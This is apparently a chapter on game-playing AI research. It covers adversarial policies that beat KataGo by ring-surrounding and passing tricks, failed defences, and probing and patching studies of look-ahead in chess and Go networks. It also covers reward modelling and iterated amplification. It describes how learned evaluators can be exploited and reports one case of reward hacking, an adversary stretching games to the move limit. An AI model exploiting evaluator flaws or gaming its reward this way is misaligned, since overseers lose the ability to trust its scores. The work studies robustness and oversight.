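The adversary learned from games against KataGo, using much the same training method as AlphaZero. The main difference was in its search, which chose the adversary's moves with the usual formula but sampled KataGo's moves from the probabilities that KataGo's own policy network produced.

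Suppose the adversary can make a threat that almost wins the game if KataGo ignores it (+0.9) and almost loses it if KataGo defends (−0.9). An ordinary search would expect the defence and reject the threat. But if KataGo's network gives the defence a probability of only 2%, the adversary's search values the threat at

0.98 × 0.9 − 0.02 × 0.9 ≈ 0.86

and plays it. This treats KataGo as if it played without a search, so the prediction gets worse as KataGo searches more. Simulating KataGo's search as well would be more accurate but far more expensive.

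The adversary started with random weights and would have lost every game against a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues first trained it against early, weak KataGo networks. They switched to a harder opponent whenever the adversary won more than half its games, or three-quarters in the later stages. By the end it was playing the strongest network, which ran up to 131,072 simulations per move. The adversary could also learn from lost games because it used KataGo's extra training targets, such as who owns each point at the end of the game.

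The strongest adversary took 2,223 V100 GPU-days to train, or about $133,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour. That is about 14% of the compute Wang and colleagues estimate was used to train the KataGo network it attacked, but more than four times the compute of Wu's original KataGo run. A version trained with about half the compute of the strongest adversary won 94% of its games against KataGo with 4,096 simulations per move.

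### Winning by passing

The first successful attack took much less compute, about 20 GPU-days, and worked against KataGo when it played without search. It exploited the way a game of Go ends. When both players pass, the game ends and each side counts its stones and territory. Before counting, human players agree on which stones could not escape capture and remove them. Under the computer rules used in the tests, all stones stay on the board, and an empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones.

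The adversary secured one corner and scattered weak stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passed without capturing them, the adversary passed too, and the scattered stones stopped most of KataGo's area from counting. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. On average, it predicted one move before the end that it would win by about 134 points, and it then lost by 86.

Some people suggested that KataGo had learned the human custom of passing once the game seems won, as a human might have done in these positions. But Wang and colleagues had switched off its options for human-style play. KataGo had also trained on these rules, among others, and receives the rules as an input, so it lost under rules its developer had given it. This resembles the komi experiment described earlier, except that here the network had the information it needed and still predicted the wrong result.

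Even so, the passing attack is weak evidence about KataGo at full strength. With eight simulations per move, KataGo lost only 15% of games to the standard version of this adversary, and with 32 it was safe. Wang and colleagues wrote a simple patch that stops KataGo from passing while it has useful moves left. The adversary then lost all 1,600 test games.

The patch created a new weakness. In some positions, called seki, whoever plays first loses stones, so both sides should pass. The patched program couldn't pass, and another adversary learned to set up such positions and win.

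### Winning by surrounding a ring

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched program. The new adversary found a different strategy, the cyclic attack, which also works against KataGo without the patch:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

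"Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs" estimates that KataGo is already superhuman at 128 simulations per move. At ten million, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary was tested in only 50 games. Its true win rate there could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, but even the low end is remarkably high for such a weak player. A beginner on the research team beat the adversary, and it ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server.

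One game against KataGo shows how the attack works. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passed 90% before move 10. At move 20, the adversary began to build a small group that looked doomed. KataGo surrounded the group, and the adversary spent more than 100 moves slowly encircling the stones KataGo had used to do so. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved those stones with moves that a human might find after a few months of playing Go. It didn't, and it lost the game because it lost the stones. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its winning chances at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

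### Why does KataGo misjudge a ring?

In Go, touching stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures it by filling all its liberties. In this hypothetical corner of a larger fight, White (W) has a ring around four black stones (B), and other black stones surround the ring:

```
B B B B B B B
B W W W W W B
B W . . . W B
B W . B B W .
B W . B B W .
B W W W W W B
B B B B B B B
```

White's ring has seven liberties, five inside and two on the right, and Black can capture it by filling them all. If it is White's turn, White can save the ring by capturing the four black stones inside, which have only four liberties. A person can see by counting that White mustn't wait too long.

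Wu suggested that the network counts some of the ring's liberties more than once. Most of its layers combine information only from neighbouring points, so information about a long group has to pass from stone to stone. In a ring it can travel all the way round, and the network may count the same liberties again. It could then count seven liberties as 14 and evaluate the ring as safe. Rings are rare in normal games, so self-play would seldom correct the mistake.

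Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring itself was responsible by comparing pairs of almost identical positions. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring without affecting which groups were safe or what the best move was. Many KataGo networks still evaluated the two positions very differently. The largest differences were in two or three of the 256 channels of layer 26, and later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This is good evidence that KataGo reacts to the ring itself, but not that it counts liberties twice. The error may start before layer 26.

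### Other Go programs have the same weakness

AlphaZero lacks KataGo's additions, so it might not have had the same weakness. Wang and colleagues tried their adversary, without further training, on two closer copies of AlphaZero, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These win rates are low, but the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, and even the best human players almost never beat these programs.

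Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, did much better after studying the adversary's games and learning to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on the public server. He also won after giving it nine free stones at the start, an enormous advantage, and beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they ran 100,000 simulations per move. Other players have since used the method against ELF OpenGo and against FineArt, a closed program from Tencent. The weakness therefore probably comes from something these programs share rather than from KataGo's particular additions.

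Finbarr Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a private replica of AlphaZero. The opponent won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it ran 800 simulations per move. They told Wang and colleagues that the replica used the original code and matched the original's strength. However, nobody had tested it at 800 simulations against KataGo or a human, and indirect comparisons put it anywhere from the world's top 300 players to slightly above the best. AlphaZero could also search far more than that in its matches. So AlphaZero had weaknesses that training could find, but it isn't clear whether it would have lost games because of them at full strength.

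### Does more search solve the problem?

More search makes the attack harder. Wang and colleagues took ten positions where KataGo, using 1,600 simulations per move, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 simulations, it found a winning move in eight.

But after training against opponents that searched more, the adversary set traps that took longer to close. In games it won against KataGo at 10 million simulations, the capture came on average 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it, compared with 6.4 in games against a weaker search. The search must look past all these moves to reach a position where the ring has been captured and the value network no longer misjudges it. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million simulations, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion.

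### Three attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu set about 0.08% of KataGo's training games to start from ring positions, many of which he had chosen by hand. Within months, the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, after which it won 47% of games against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations. It still surrounded rings, but in a slightly different way.

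Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of Wu's defence and two others. For each, they trained new adversaries against the defended program:

| Defence | New attack | Wins at 512 simulations | Wins at 4,096 | Wins at 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's training, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% | – | – |
| Wu's training, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
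| Wu's training, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, continued from earlier rounds | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – |
| A transformer network | Ring | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo unnecessarily gave up two stones, apparently predicting that it could capture one back. But the rule against repeating an earlier position made the recapture illegal. KataGo had trained with this rule, and its inputs mark such moves as illegal.

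Wu added examples of the gift attack and the latest ring attack to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary no longer won at all, and the ring adversary won 3% of games at 4,096 simulations. But Tseng and colleagues trained an older ring adversary for another 293 GPU-days, or about $18,000 at the same rental price, and it won 75% of its games. Training on known attacks worked well against those attacks but didn't teach KataGo to handle rings in general.

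The second defence repeated this process nine times. In each round, KataGo learned to beat the latest adversary, and the adversary then learned to beat the new KataGo. Finding the attacks took 5,114 GPU-days and defending against them took 282, so the defence was limited mainly by the computation needed to find attacks to learn from. Searching more made the final program harder to beat with some new attacks, but the ninth adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 simulations. The training also seems to have weakened KataGo's normal play, since the original version beat the defended one in 66% of games at 4,096 simulations.

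These rounds resemble AlphaStar's league. Adding exploiters to the league made AlphaStar stronger, but the Go results suggest that this would not necessarily protect it against a new exploiter. AlphaStar might have done better because its league had a more varied population.

The third defence tested whether the layers that combine neighbouring points were to blame. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a transformer, a network that can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. Its opponent still won 78% of games by surrounding a ring, which suggests that the usual type of layer isn't the only cause. The researchers suspect self-play, because an agent that meets only opponents like itself may never learn that it misjudges rings. That is plausible, but they didn't test a strong Go program trained in another way. The transformer was also weaker than KataGo and had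 much less training, so a larger one might do better.

Tseng and colleagues report that another group combined the two types of network and got a program that was harder to attack but still vulnerable. Their study doesn't cover the larger networks that KataGo's developer began releasing in May 2024.

Later work has looked for ways to find failures with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches directly for situations that agents handle badly, without training an opponent. This could supply more examples for a defence, but a bad position is only useful to an attacker who can reach it in a game. Wang and colleagues built a position by hand that a normal game would be unlikely to reach. Black has a simple winning strategy in it, but KataGo, playing both sides, lost 40% of the time as Black.

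### Is this a problem of alignment or of skill?

KataGo predicted that it was winning as it fell into these traps, so its losses don't suggest that it had learned a goal other than winning. It misjudged the position, unlike the agent in the red-door example, which skilfully pursues the wrong goal. On this view, the attacks revealed a lack of skill in unusual positions.

But KataGo's value network, like AlphaZero's, can also be seen as a learned objective. On this view, a search that protects a doomed ring because the network overrates it is optimizing the wrong objective well. The better description depends on whether we treat the value network as part of the program's knowledge or its goal.

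Either way, the result matters for alignment because many proposals rely on a learned network to evaluate another system's behaviour. The evaluator can be accurate in almost every normal case and still have rare errors that the other system learns to exploit. In these experiments, adversaries trained with ordinary reinforcement learning found such errors without any information about where they were.

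Training the gift adversary produced a small example of reward hacking, in which an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. The software stopped long games after a fixed number of moves and scored the position as it stood. The adversary learned to drag out games, and eventually 59% of them reached this limit. Tseng and colleagues worried that it could win this way from positions it would lose if play continued. They first counted every such game as a loss for the adversary, which reduced the share of games reaching the limit to 22%. They then made the penalty worse than for any normal defeat, which reduced the share to zero.

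Exploitability also needs a different standard from average strength, because every program has some weaknesses in a game as complex as Go. Tseng and colleagues propose calling a system exploitable if an ordinary skilled person could consistently do much better than it after taking over at a moment chosen by an all-knowing observer. By this standard, a program can lose to a stronger player without being exploitable. All the defended Go programs failed the test, because even amateurs could almost always avoid the traps the programs fell into.

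### What did the researchers need access to?

Training the adversary required running KataGo's network many times, but not reading its weights. The strongest adversary played about a million games with 600 simulations per move, and Tseng and colleagues say that roughly half of the simulations in such a search call the victim's network. If the adversary made 100 moves per game, that comes to about 30 billion evaluations. A company could in principle allow that many evaluations without releasing the weights, but having a copy was far more practical. The early KataGo networks were also important because they gave the adversary opponents it could beat at the start of training.

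The researchers needed KataGo's weights to compare activity inside the network and to train defended versions of it. The transformer experiment required training code and computing power, but no existing weights.

To play the ring attack by hand, people needed only a record of the adversary's games and a program to play against. But people had used KataGo heavily since 2019 without finding a consistent way to exploit this weakness, so public play alone would probably not have revealed it soon. OpenAI's Arena produced 7,257 games, less than 1% of the number the Go adversary played in training. OpenAI Five's record there is therefore weak evidence that it had no similar flaw.

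Once the attack was public, an expert could have tried it on AlphaGo Zero in an afternoon if DeepMind had let them play against it.

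## Do the networks plan ahead without a search program?

Leela Chess Zero can find winning sacrifices with its tree search switched off, when its network evaluates the position only once. A human player would usually find such a move by working out what happens next. The network may do something similar internally, or it may have learned to recognize positions where a sacrifice works.

A network looks ahead if it uses information about future moves when choosing the present one. This matters for alignment because a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that itself searches for actions that score well on some internal objective, needs information about where its actions lead. But a network searches only if it also compares several continuations, and a mesa-optimizer needs an objective by which to compare them. Evidence of look-ahead is therefore necessary, but far from sufficient, to show that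 a chess network is a mesa-optimizer.

### Looking for a plan in one chess position

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, searched for signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero's network. In one of their positions, White can force a win:

1. White moves a knight to g6.
2. Black has to take the knight with a pawn.
3. White moves a rook from d4 to h4, which is checkmate.

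The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third move. Without it, the knight move would just lose a piece.

When the network evaluates this position, each layer computes numbers called activations. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied is a 15-layer transformer with 768 activations per square of the board at each layer. If the network plans the rook move, information about that move should be somewhere in these activations before White moves.

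One way to look for planning is probing. Researchers record the network's activations for thousands of positions and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from them, such as the square where the third move will land. If the probe can pick out h4 in a position it has never seen, the activations contain information about the rook move. But the probe might work out the answer itself from the positions of the pieces, which the activations also contain. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on a network with random weights. Even if the first probe passes this check, that doesn't show that the network uses the information.

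Jenner and colleagues tested this with activation patching. They ran the network on the original position and on a "corrupted" version that differs only on the square h6, where a pawn blocks the rook's check so that the knight sacrifice no longer works. They then ran the network on the original position again, but replaced the activations of one square at one layer with those from the corrupted version. If this makes the network much less likely to choose the knight move, the network was using information stored on that square.

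In this position, the square with the largest effect changes from layer to layer:

| Part of the network | Most important square | Probable reason |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | h6 | It is the only square that differs between the two positions |
| Middle layers | h4 | The rook will move there on the third move |
| Late layers | g6 | The network calculates the knight move's probability partly from this square |

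The result for h4 is the surprising one. The square has the same contents in both positions, so its activations can differ only because of information from elsewhere on the board. The network uses this information to choose a move by a different piece to a different square.

### What OpenAI Five's memory contained

The first study of planning in one of these systems was *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019). The researchers had inside access, since Zhang and Wolski worked at OpenAI. They applied probes to the memory that OpenAI Five's network passes from one step to the next. They reasoned that a plan lasting longer than a moment should be in this memory, since the network has few other ways to keep its actions consistent.

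Their probes, which they called decoders, were small neural networks. They predicted whether a hero would soon destroy an enemy tower or reach a certain part of the map, and whether the enemy would destroy one of the team's buildings. Others predicted kills, deaths, gold and the winner. For an event *T* steps in the future, the correct answer was

γᵀ, with γ = 1 − 1/900

so a decoder's output should rise towards 1 as the event approaches. At 7.5 steps a second, an attack one minute away has a target value of about 0.61, and one five minutes away has a value of about 0.08.

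OpenAI's training system processed games in 34-second pieces, which were too short to show whether a predicted attack happened a minute later. Raiman and colleagues solved this by using the decoder's own prediction at the end of each piece in place of the later outcome. Value networks learn about distant rewards in much the same way.

Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map, and 55 seconds later the team was about to carry it out. By then the decoders were also predicting an attack on towers inside the enemy base, which came 29 seconds later. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on another base tower but stopped when an enemy hero came to defend it.

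This shows that the memory contains information about what the team will do, but a good spectator can often predict an attack too. A team that has just won a fight beside a tower will probably attack the tower next, whether or not it planned to. The decoders could also predict which buildings the enemy would destroy, and these predictions kept improving until the end of training, long after those about the team's own attacks had levelled off. OpenAI Five doesn't choose the enemy's attacks, so predicting an event from its memory is not enough to show that it planned the event.

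Raiman and colleagues don't report training the same decoders on the current state of the game instead of the network's memory. This comparison would have been useful because, if the decoders did equally well on the game state, the memory would add nothing that looks like a plan. The researchers also didn't alter the memory to see whether the heroes behaved differently.

Activation patching could be that second test. An experimenter would find two similar moments in which the decoders predict attacks on different towers, then copy the memory from one into the other. If the heroes changed course, that would show the memory contains something that guides them. Outsiders can't try this without the weights.

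### Does Leela Zero play out ladders in its head?

Learning to look ahead could be especially useful for AlphaZero-style networks because they are trained to predict the result of a search. A network might make this prediction by carrying out a small search of its own. Du (2023), in *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, tested one case in Leela Zero, the open copy of AlphaGo Zero.

The test used ladders, which are diagonal chases that normally end in a capture at the edge of the board. If the defender already has a stone in the path, called a ladder breaker, the chased group escapes. In *How LZ reads out ladders*, on a Go forum, xela points out that following a ladder to its end can take about 60 moves. A human beginner would go through them one at a time.

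Du made 50 pairs of boards that were identical except for a ladder breaker. Leela Zero's network gave the move that continues the ladder a geometric mean probability of 39.7% without the breaker and 3.4% with it. Du then patched activations from the boards with a breaker into the boards without one.

The network has 40 layers, each with 256 channels. A channel holds one number for every point on the board. Patching channel 118 alone in the first five layers produced 79.9% of the full change in log probability, enough to lower a probability of 39.7% to about 5.6%. The next most important channel produced 15.7% of the full change.

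The speed of this judgement is strong evidence that the network doesn't calculate the ladder step by step. Each layer of Leela Zero can pass information across at most two points of the board. In one of Du's examples, information about the breaker needs at least four layers to reach the start of the ladder, and the network has formed its judgement by then, which leaves no layers for playing out the chase. Du concludes that Leela Zero reads ladders with simple heuristics.

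Some other channels' activations looked like a playout of the ladder when Du plotted them, but patching showed that these channels had no causal role in the network's choice. A researcher who had only looked at the activations, or trained a probe on them, could easily have mistaken these channels for a plan. The information in OpenAI Five's memory could likewise have no causal role in its choices.

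Still, ladders are a weak test of planning. A simple ladder always follows the same diagonal path, so a network can judge it by checking whether the defender has a stone on that path. Channel 118 seems to do roughly this, since it responded almost the same way after Du moved a stone so that there was no longer a ladder. Du also examined only one of the four directions in detail. Complicated fights have no fixed path to check, so the network may handle them differently.

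### Leela Chess Zero uses information about its future moves

Jenner and colleagues therefore chose positions where simple rules were likely to fail. They started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess website Lichess, each with one winning line of at least three moves, and kept those that met these conditions:

- A very small Leela network, with 390,000 weights, gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of 10% or less.
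- The network they were studying, with 109 million weights, gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The small network gave the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one obvious way for the game to continue.

About 22,500 puzzles were left, or 2.5% of the original set. The small network also helped select the corrupted positions. A change to the board had to lower the large network's probability for the correct move below 10% while barely affecting the small network. This makes the experiments more likely to detect whatever the large network does that the small one can't.

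Their first result confirms the pattern from the example above. They measured the effect of each patch in log odds,

ln(p / (1 − p))

where *p* is the probability of the correct first move. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, the same as a drop in probability from 50% to 13%. For comparison, they took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 or so squares with no special role. These averaged 0.55.

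The second result concerns attention heads, which a transformer uses to move information between squares. For each chess position, every head calculates a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that set how much information each square receives from every other. Leela's network has 360 heads, so it uses about 1.5 million attention weights per position.

One head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square (from h4 to g6 in the example). Jenner and colleagues set the head's attention weight between those two squares to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. A fall of 1.5 would lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect.

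Jenner and colleagues also found heads that follow the way pieces move: 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. If the third move is a rook move, the rook heads might help the network work out what the rook could do from its new square. In puzzles whose winning line continues past the third move, they blocked the information that these heads carry away from that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces made little difference.

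They also trained a probe to predict the square where the third move lands. When applied after layer 12, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

These experiments are strong evidence for look-ahead, because the patching results show that the network uses the information the probe can read. Jenner and colleagues found similar effects on the network's prediction of who will win, so the information affects more than its choice of move.

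However, the 92% applies only to difficult, forced puzzles that the network solves, and it would probably be much lower in ordinary positions. The selection also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent replies by moving to the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, compared with 47% in the original set. In the other puzzles, most of the effects were weaker, and the single weight in layer 12 mattered less than the head's remaining weights combined.

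Patching the square of the opponent's reply had little effect of its own, which is also odd because a player who looks ahead has to consider the reply. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may be too obvious in these puzzles to matter. They acknowledge that they can't describe the full calculation and that they tested for only one line of play, not for a comparison between lines.

### Does the network compare different lines?

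In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested the same network for look-ahead over more moves and in positions with two good options.

Probes could still detect where the fifth move would land, though less accurately than the third. Their accuracy for the seventh move, the player's own fourth, was low but better than on a random network. The head in layer 12 also seems to carry information back from the fifth move to the first. Its effect depended on how the moves were related, and was strongest when the opponent captured a piece that had just moved and the player then moved to a different square. The same pattern appeared at the start of a line and two moves later, which suggests the network reuses one mechanism instead of learning a separate rule for each distance.

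To test whether the network compares lines, Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines, A and B, where the network gave each first move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of line B's *third* move often made the network more likely to choose line A's *first* move, and vice versa. The network therefore uses information about the continuations of both lines.

It is less clear that it compares them. The probabilities of all moves must add up to 100%, so anything that weakens one move strengthens the others. Suppose the network gives both first moves a score of 2 and all other moves very low scores. The two moves then have a probability of 50% each. If a patch lowers B's score to 1, A's probability rises to

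e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 73%

although A's own score has not changed. Two independent chains of look-ahead, each supporting its own first move, would produce this result without any step at which the network weighs one outcome against the other.

Whether this counts as search depends partly on the definition. A program searches in a simple sense if it scores several lines separately and plays the best one, provided that the scores depend on where the lines lead. But the scores could also come from recognising familiar combinations. A network that has seen thousands of sacrifices beside a trapped king might store the rook's destination as part of the pattern, without working out what happens next. Cruz says that the experiments can't definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

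Testing the network on positions unlike any in its training games might help separate the two explanations. A general procedure for following moves should still work on strange arrangements of pieces, while a store of familiar combinations should fail. Cruz suggests this kind of test for future work. Experimenters would need to make sure the positions were unfamiliar to the network, not just to people.

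### Finding the winning move without playing it

The network doesn't always play the right move, even when its look-ahead finds it. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, since revised) studied the same Leela network with a method called the logit lens. This method feeds the activations from an intermediate layer into the network's output stage to show which move the network would choose if it stopped at that layer.

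Sandmann and colleagues call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move was the network's top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the end. They found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved, using selection rules similar to those of Jenner and colleagues. About 46% of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. Most of the winning lines involve a sacrifice, and in 68% of the forgotten puzzles the network chose a quiet move instead.

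The network still looked ahead in these positions. A probe predicted the third move's destination square with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Patching that square and cutting the connection in layer 12 both lowered the probability of the correct move, as they had before. The network seems to have found the winning line but chosen a different move.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play. To test this, they tried to make the network place less weight on the opponent's threats by adding a fixed set of calculated numbers to a late layer's activations. The change recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures.

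This is good evidence that caution contributes to the problem, but it may not fully explain it. With the same change, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The change seems to make the network play more boldly overall, and bold moves tend to solve chess puzzles. The last layer is very useful in normal games. In a tournament between the choices of different layers, the full network was rated 2,268, while the second-to-last layer was rated only 1,670.

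Training doesn't seem to have taught the network to prefer quiet moves in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues found that, on the forgotten puzzles, the search that generates Leela's training data gave the correct move an average of 93.1% of its visits. The network probably learned a preference for cautious moves that works in most games but fails in these rare positions.

In 97% of these puzzles, the network's value output also conflicts with its policy output, giving a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move the network chose. An observer who identified the look-ahead mechanism and concluded that the network would play the best line it had found would predict the wrong move in all of these positions.

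### Is there an objective behind the look-ahead?

No one has shown that any of these networks uses an internal objective to choose between future positions. In Leela, the value output predicts who will win, but it can't be the objective that guides the choice of move, because the policy output is computed in a separate branch at the end of the network and doesn't receive that prediction. Such an objective would have to be in the layers the two branches share.

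The network's layers may be able to look ahead and play well without representing "winning" anywhere as a single criterion. They might instead contain one mechanism that favours a first move when it leads to checkmate, another for winning the queen, and a third for escaping a threat. Cruz's results partly fit this picture. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues identified matters more in lines that end in checkmate, while another head in the same layer matters more in lines that don't.

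To test directly for planning, an experimenter could look for activations that represent how good a *future* position is, then try to change them so that the network treats a different outcome, such as losing its own queen, as the best result. If one small change led the network to give away its queen by many different routes in many types of position, that would be strong evidence that it has an objective and would show that it searches for ways to achieve it. If each type of position needed a separate change, the network would be more likely to have a collection of specialised mechanisms.

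None of these studies includes such a test. Sandmann and colleagues came closest, since their single change affected play in many different puzzles. But that change altered how cautiously the network played, and the bolder moves were still a means of winning the game. Researchers have also found look-ahead in small networks that play Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle.

### Which experiments were possible in 2018?

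Suppose DeepMind and OpenAI had released their networks in 2018. Some of this work could have started immediately, but other parts depended on later networks or methods:

| Experiment | Possible in 2018 with the weights? |
|---|---|
| Predicting events from OpenAI Five's memory | Yes, with an early version of the agent |
| Probing AlphaZero's network for future moves | Yes |
| Patching single squares in AlphaZero's network | Yes in principle, but the method was not yet in use for this purpose |
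| Patching ladder positions in a Go network | Yes in principle, if the network could read ladders |
| Reading a move from each layer with the logit lens | Yes in principle, but the method dates from 2020 |
| Tracing information through Leela's attention heads | No, because AlphaZero's network has no attention heads |

Computing power would not have been a serious obstacle, since trained networks need little of it to run. Jenner and colleagues needed about a day on a fast GPU for all their experiments, and Cruz needed two days on a single RTX 3070 Ti, a consumer graphics card.

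The methods are also simple to use once someone has invented them. Activation patching only requires copying numbers from one run of a network into another. Du credits it to Jesse Vig and colleagues, who introduced it for language models in 2020. The logit lens appeared the same year, also for language models. A researcher with AlphaZero's weights could have invented similar methods earlier, but most of the work on Leela borrowed techniques from research on language models.

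The attention-head results depended on a change in the networks' design. Early Leela networks, like AlphaZero's, consist of layers that combine information from neighbouring squares. Information about a square still tends to stay in the same place from layer to layer, as Du found in Leela Zero, so patching individual squares could have worked. But these networks have no table of connections between squares, so a researcher could not look up the link from h4 to g6 and cut it.

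The ladder study also needed a later Go network, because early versions of Leela Zero couldn't read ladders. Open weights allowed simpler comparisons without the new methods. xela modified Leela Zero to compare how older and newer networks handled the same ladder position, examining the network's initial output and the search separately.

One released network would not have been enough for some experiments. Jenner and colleagues used a much weaker network to find suitable puzzles and corrupted positions. They could download one because the Leela project had published networks of many sizes and strengths. To allow the same approach with AlphaZero, DeepMind would have had to release some of its early training versions or a smaller network.

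## Could they have tested how people supervise a stronger system?

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, call the move exceptionally strong and use it as an example of machine knowledge that people lacked. But when AlphaGo played it, experts had no reliable way to tell whether it was brilliant or a mistake. AlphaGo's own evaluation would not have settled the question, because it could be wrong, as it was after Lee's move 78 two games later.

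Anyone who supervises a system more skilled than themselves loses the benefit of its extra skill if they forbid every action that looks strange. But if they allow strange actions, they may miss errors or fail to notice that the system is pursuing something they don't want.

### Brilliant moves and exploited bugs

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use AlphaGo's move 37 to explain why alignment is difficult. They want machine learning to produce creative solutions like this one, which they describe as a move no human would have recommended, but not degenerate solutions, such as exploiting a simulator bug to collect reward. Both kinds look odd and can score well, so the agent has to understand what its user intended.

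It is easy to state what an agent should achieve in Go because the rules determine who won, but no such rule exists for answering emails or running a business. Leike and colleagues therefore propose reward modelling, in which a person gives feedback on an agent's behaviour and a separate network, the reward model, learns to predict that feedback. The agent then trains on the reward model's output. They assume that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour.

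This assumption holds at the end of a Go game but is much less reliable in the middle. A moderate player can tell who won a finished game, but even professionals found move 37 hard to judge. Leike and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, and "Is this a good move?" is one. They expect it to hold if the user also asks for an explanation, since an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce. A Go program could explain a move by listing the continuations it expects. A weaker player could follow each line but might not notice that the list omits the reply that refutes the move.

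Leike and colleagues suggest using agents trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate tasks they can't evaluate unaided. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, had proposed a related scheme a year earlier, with AlphaGo Zero as his example.

### Christiano's analogy with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano published *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* on 19 October 2017, the same day as DeepMind's paper in *Nature*. He saw the program as a proof of concept for an alignment strategy that others later called iterated distillation and amplification. The table shows how the two correspond, using a version of the strategy in which a person directs the amplification:

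| Step | AlphaGo Zero | Christiano's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Start with a weak policy | The network proposes moves and predicts the winner | A model gives quick answers to questions |
| Amplify it | MCTS uses the network many times to choose a better move | A person splits a question into parts, gives them to many copies of the model and combines the answers |
| Distil the result | Training teaches the network to predict the search's choice | Training teaches the model to give the combined answer directly |
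| Repeat | The better network guides the next search | The person works with copies of the better model |

Suppose the person consults two copies of the model each time, and the first model contributes nothing. If the imitation is perfect, after one round the model answers as well as one person working alone. After two rounds it matches a person with two such assistants, or three people in all, and after three rounds it matches seven. After *n* rounds it matches 2ⁿ − 1 people, or 1,023 after ten rounds.

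Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward, and nobody knows how to write one that captures everything people care about. Christiano's strategy does not require such a reward. Instead, it trains the model towards a point where further amplification would no longer change its answers. If each round of amplification preserves the model's alignment, the final model should be both powerful and aligned. Christiano thought that letting a model "think longer" might preserve alignment if the model was close enough to being aligned at the start. He did not think tree search would do so if a system used it to achieve a simple goal in the real world.

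He also claimed that researchers could put a candidate solution directly into AlphaGo Zero's architecture and learn from experiments straight away. An experimenter could have done this without DeepMind's weights by keeping the published training loop and replacing MCTS with another way of improving on the network's first answer, though they would have had to pay for the training.

### Where the result of the game comes in

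Christiano's post describes the amplification step as MCTS plus a rollout to see who wins. A reader later pointed out that AlphaGo Zero has no rollouts, because its search uses the value network instead. The first AlphaGo used rollouts, but it searched only in matches, after training. It therefore lacked the loop that interested Christiano, in which the network learns from its own improved choices.

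The two-step scheme still holds after this correction, but the correction shows that AlphaGo Zero gets most of its information about who is really winning from the results of self-play games. Its distillation step therefore both imitates the search and compares the network's predictions with those results, which no network produced.

A model that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no equivalent of a game's result to learn from. A participant in the discussion of Christiano's post noted that somebody wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random. Another participant agreed that this makes AlphaGo Zero better grounded than iterated amplification in general.

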